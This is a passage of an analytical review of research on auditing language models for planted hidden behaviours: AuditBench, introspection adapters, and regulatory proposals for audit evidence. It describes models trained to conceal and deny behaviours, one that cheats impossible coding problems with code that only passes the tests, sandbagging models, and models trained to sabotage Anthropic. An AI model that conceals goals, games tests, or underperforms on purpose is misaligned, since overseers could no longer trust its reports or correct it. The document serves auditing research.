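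Agents did better with only the pretraining text than with all the training data. Given all the data, they assumed that the problem came from later training and mostly searched there. Agents with only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

In a typical success without any data, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions of the target's activations, which labelled this a known bias of reward models. Agents with these descriptions didn't find significantly more odd habits than other agents. The descriptions mainly helped them work out what the habits had in common.

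This is the best result for inspection in any of these contests, but it has two weaknesses. First, the researchers partly knew where to look. They read activations from just before the middle of the model, where Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for reward-model bias. When they used a layer two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions mentioned particular biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

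The other weakness is that the verbaliser, the copy of the target that writes the descriptions, also has weights trained on the Oxford documents. It might detect only "chocolate in a recipe" in the activations and supply the explanation from memory. The explanation would still be useful to an auditor, because that memory comes from the target's training, but it wouldn't show that the target was thinking about reward models when it wrote the recipe.

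### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

The results of a contest with a single target may depend more on that target than on the tools, so Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. One model flatters its users, one subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and one gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

The researchers planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, by training models on conversations that showed it or on documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess. The milder method used examples of replies that revealed nothing, and the stronger one also penalised confessions. This produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

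The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end, it made ten predictions about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if another model judged that any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool, or 896 times per tool. These are some of the overall results:

| Extra tool | Uses the model's internals? | Success rate |
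|---|---|---|
| Continuation tools with a helper model | No | 51.6–58.0% |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuation tools without a helper | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, Anthropic's audit tool | No | 30.9% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The continuation tools have the target continue a text instead of answering a question. When a helper model wrote many different texts for the target to continue, these tools did better than all five tools that used the target's internals.

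The target's training mattered as much as the tool. Across all the tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On these models, the inspection tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, the average across all tools was 22.2%. On these models, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve made the agent less successful.

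The best tool succeeded 58.0% of the time overall and 86.6% of the time on the easiest group. A model trained on documents can produce similar text when it continues a passage, so the auditor may be seeing traces of the training data. Those traces may explain much of the success, as in the game with the hidden goal, although this time the auditor needed only the model's outputs.

Behavioural tools probably also did better on AuditBench because auditors had to find out what a model does, which its outputs can reveal. In the other game, they had to find out what information the model had about why it behaved as it did, and a model could put chocolate in a recipe for many different reasons.

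"Black-box" tools can also require more access than the name suggests. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep secrets and designed ways to uncover them, with and without access to activations. They count a method as black-box if it requires only choosing the model's input and reading what the model writes next. This includes having the model continue the user's side of a conversation, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. An outside auditor may therefore be unable to use the tools that worked best in AuditBench. According to Cywiński and colleagues, outside auditors generally have only black-box access to unreleased models.

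Inspection can work well when the secret is a single word. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), researchers trained models to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They then converted the activations at each layer into token probabilities. When a model whose word was "smile" gave hints, the probability of "smile" peaked around layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote the word. The method outputs only tokens, so it suits one-word secrets particularly well. A goal such as pleasing a reward model would be much harder to recognise from a list of likely words.

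### Why a good tool may not help an auditor

Some of the tools in AuditBench revealed useful evidence when researchers tested them in isolation, but didn't help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. One reason is that the agent often didn't use its tools. In two-thirds of the runs where it had the simplest continuation tool, the agent never used it.

A tool can also distract the agent from a better approach. When it had summaries of Petri's conversations, the agent questioned the target only about a third as often. It more often identified a model that defers to users even when they're wrong (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone), but less often identified a model that withholds information to protect animals (37 of 64 runs, compared with 60).

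Even when the agent saw the right evidence, it sometimes drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to programming competitions, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

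The worst tool was steering towards honesty, in which the researchers altered the models' activations along a direction that separated honest from dishonest replies. The altered models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, which wasted the agent's time. This result is a reason for caution about using such steering to get truthful self-reports.

Inspection helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of proposals to regulate AI. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs on one version of the model. It did so in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations, and 15 with two of the continuation tools. For the model that favoured Anthropic's staff, no inspection tool helped, but with a continuation tool the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions.

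These rankings partly depend on the agent's skill. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest more capable agents may need less help to use a tool well, so a tool that failed with Claude Haiku 4.5 could still be useful to a more capable agent or a person.

### Training a model to report what it has learned

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, combined the two kinds of check by changing a model's weights so that it would describe its own behaviour. Their method has four steps:

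1. Take one original model and train hundreds of copies, each with a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks.
2. Train one small set of extra weights, called an introspection adapter, that makes each copy describe its own behaviour when asked.
3. Train the adapter further to prefer accurate descriptions to invented ones.
4. Add the adapter to a copy with an unknown behaviour, and ask.

On AuditBench, agents succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter. In Shenoy and colleagues' comparison, they succeeded 53% of the time with the next-best tool and 44% with the best inspection tool. But Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58.0% for their best tool, so the adapter's lead may be only one percentage point.

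The researchers also tried an adapter on a rebuilt version of the model with the hidden goal. Over 100 questions, the model's answers disclosed 16 of the 52 preferences, compared with 2 without the adapter, but never mentioned the goal of pleasing a reward model.

A harder test used two models that sandbag, meaning that they deliberately underperform. In the original contest, ten detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. With an adapter, the two models claimed some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of their replies, compared with 15.8% for similar models that don't sandbag. Such a claim is about 2.1 times as likely from a sandbagging model, so if a checker thought there was a 10% chance that a model was sandbagging, one claim would raise that estimate to only 19%. The models also described the details incorrectly. The researchers used an adapter whose training had included sandbagging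 because it worked better on these two models.

False reports are a general problem with the method. When a model lacks the behaviours that the adapter learned to describe, the adapter tends to make the model claim to have them anyway. An auditor should therefore treat the model's reports as suggestions to test against its behaviour.

It isn't clear whether the correct reports are grounded. The adapter and the questions are the same for every model, so if two models consistently give different reports, the difference must come from their earlier training. But that training could have produced the behaviour and the description separately, which would be causal bypassing. Shenoy and colleagues think the models already contain the information, because adding a single fixed pattern to the activations of a smaller model more than doubled its rate of correct descriptions. They don't claim that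 their models introspect in the strict sense.

### Whether planted states resemble natural ones

A planted state may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas ordinary training might spread a bad tendency more widely. Shenoy and colleagues tested something close to this. When two behaviours were already in the original model before they trained any copies or the adapter, the model described them in only 8% and 10% of its replies, compared with 22% and 26% when they added the same behaviours afterwards.

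Planted states may also be harder to find, because researchers usually train the model to conceal them. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic but didn't train them to hide it. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three and didn't flag either of two harmless models. With only five models, the results are compatible with a detection rate as low as 37% or a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

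The August 2026 study *Would this change your answer?* used no planted states. It looked for unexpected behaviour that occurred naturally and edited the prompts to find its cause. It then asked agents to predict the effects of these edits. Agents that could read the model's activations did no better than agents that had only the transcript. This is a poor result for inspection on natural behaviour, but it doesn't settle how well inspection would work on a model that conceals something, because concealment could remove the evidence from the transcript.

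All 56 models in AuditBench also have a hidden behaviour, and the agent loses no points for wrong predictions. If one prediction out of ten is right in each successful run, a success rate of 58% means only about 6% of all predictions are right. An auditor of a real model doesn't know whether it has a hidden behaviour, and would need to know how often the same method gives a false positive on a model without one.

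A low detection rate matters most when an audit is used to check a model's denial. Suppose an audit detects 22% of hidden behaviours, the average for the hardest group in AuditBench, and wrongly flags 5% of harmless models. If the audit finds nothing, an initial 20% probability that the model is hiding something falls only to 17%.

Finding a hidden behaviour shows that a model's denial of it was false, but not why the model denied it. The model may be unable to describe the behaviour, or it may have learned not to. The second explanation is more likely for many of the models in AuditBench, because they confessed readily before the researchers trained them not to. The researchers know this only because they had the earlier versions.

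### What regulators should accept as evidence

In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued early on for giving auditors more access. They distinguished several levels of access, from seeing only a system's outputs, through reading documentation about it, to full access to its weights. Seth and Sankarapu use these levels to compare what AI rules require with what independent auditors can check.

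One paper reviews 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53. According to the paper, such rules increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives or won't escape control, while auditors mostly supply the results of behavioural tests. The paper accepts these tests for claims about bias or about what a model can do. But it argues that they can't verify the absence of a hidden objective, because a model that hides one during testing can produce the same test results as a model that has none.

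They propose a voluntary pilot with six parts:

- **Claim:** The developer makes a specific claim that a test can decide, such as that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons.
- **Evidence:** The developer supplies a linear probe, a patching experiment that identifies the components responsible, and a comparison showing that the mechanism appeared during safety training.
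- **Thresholds:** An independent body sets minimum results in advance, including an AUROC of at least 0.95 for the probe.
- **Secure access:** An outside verifier repeats the analysis on protected hardware that keeps the weights and training data sealed.
- **Budget:** Both sides agree on a limit to the computing power, such as one day on a single high-end chip.
- **Publication:** The verifier publishes the result, even if the analysis can't be reproduced.

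The pilot is specific enough to try, at least on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. But the first condition seems to exclude the claims that motivated the pilot. Auditors can't use a set of test questions to determine whether a model has a hidden objective, but they can already test refusals fairly well from behaviour.

The threshold for probes is also less demanding than it looks. Seth and Sankarapu base it on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' results, which ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. But in von Klinski and colleagues' tests, a rebuilt version of one of those probes scored much lower when truth conflicted with obedience, so a developer could pass or fail depending on which examples the independent body chose.

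Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that their proposal could replace one kind of weak assurance with another, and that a developer might train a model to produce convincing internal evidence. They think three separate kinds of evidence would make this harder. If the pilot fails, they want regulators to ask developers to support narrower claims. They would reconsider their position if behavioural tests began to routinely catch hidden objectives, or if pilots showed that internal evidence adds nothing to well-designed behavioural tests. AuditBench is a reason to take the second possibility seriously, although its agents were looking for behaviours and used different tools.

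Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, argue that regulators shouldn't make an explanation of a model's internals the deciding condition for using the model. A hospital lets a surgeon operate without a theory of how her brain makes decisions, relying instead on her qualifications, her results, and the power to stop her if something goes wrong. They also cite a clinical study in which a model's internal representations detected hazards 53 percentage points better than its outputs reflected them. Knowing what a model represents may therefore do little to help predict what it will do.

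They would have regulators authorise particular uses rather than models, because a model can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. In one experiment, consultants who used AI did better on many tasks, but on a harder one they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. Konrad and colleagues call their alternative calibrated verification. It asks six questions about each use:

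- Does real use stay within the authorised purpose?
- Can someone independently check the outputs?
- Does anyone monitor failures after release?
- Is a named party responsible?
- Can affected people get reasons and appeal?
- Are there set conditions for withdrawing the system?

Each answer scores 1 or 0, and the lowest score decides:

result = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆)

If a hospital's system meets every condition except allowing patients to appeal, its average is 5/6, or about 0.83, but its result is 0, and the hospital can't use it. Regulators could still consider evidence about the model's internals, but that evidence couldn't make up for an unmet condition.

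This is a sensible way to decide whether a hospital or bank may use a system whose mistakes people can see and correct. It works less well for a hidden objective that hasn't affected anything yet, because monitoring and withdrawal help only once there is something to notice. Seth and Sankarapu make the related point that people understand how aircraft and medical devices fail much better than how advanced AI fails. Konrad and colleagues themselves say that internal evidence is unnecessary when people can independently check the outputs, but nobody can independently check a model's denial that it has a hidden objective.

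The two proposals are therefore compatible for most uses, and neither currently offers a way to verify such a denial. A regulator could instead ask for narrower information, such as how often the developer's audit finds planted objectives in similar models and how often it wrongly flags harmless ones. The regulator should also ask for access to the training data. In the game with the hidden goal, a plain search of the right documents worked well without access to the model's internals, but the proposed pilot would keep the training data sealed.
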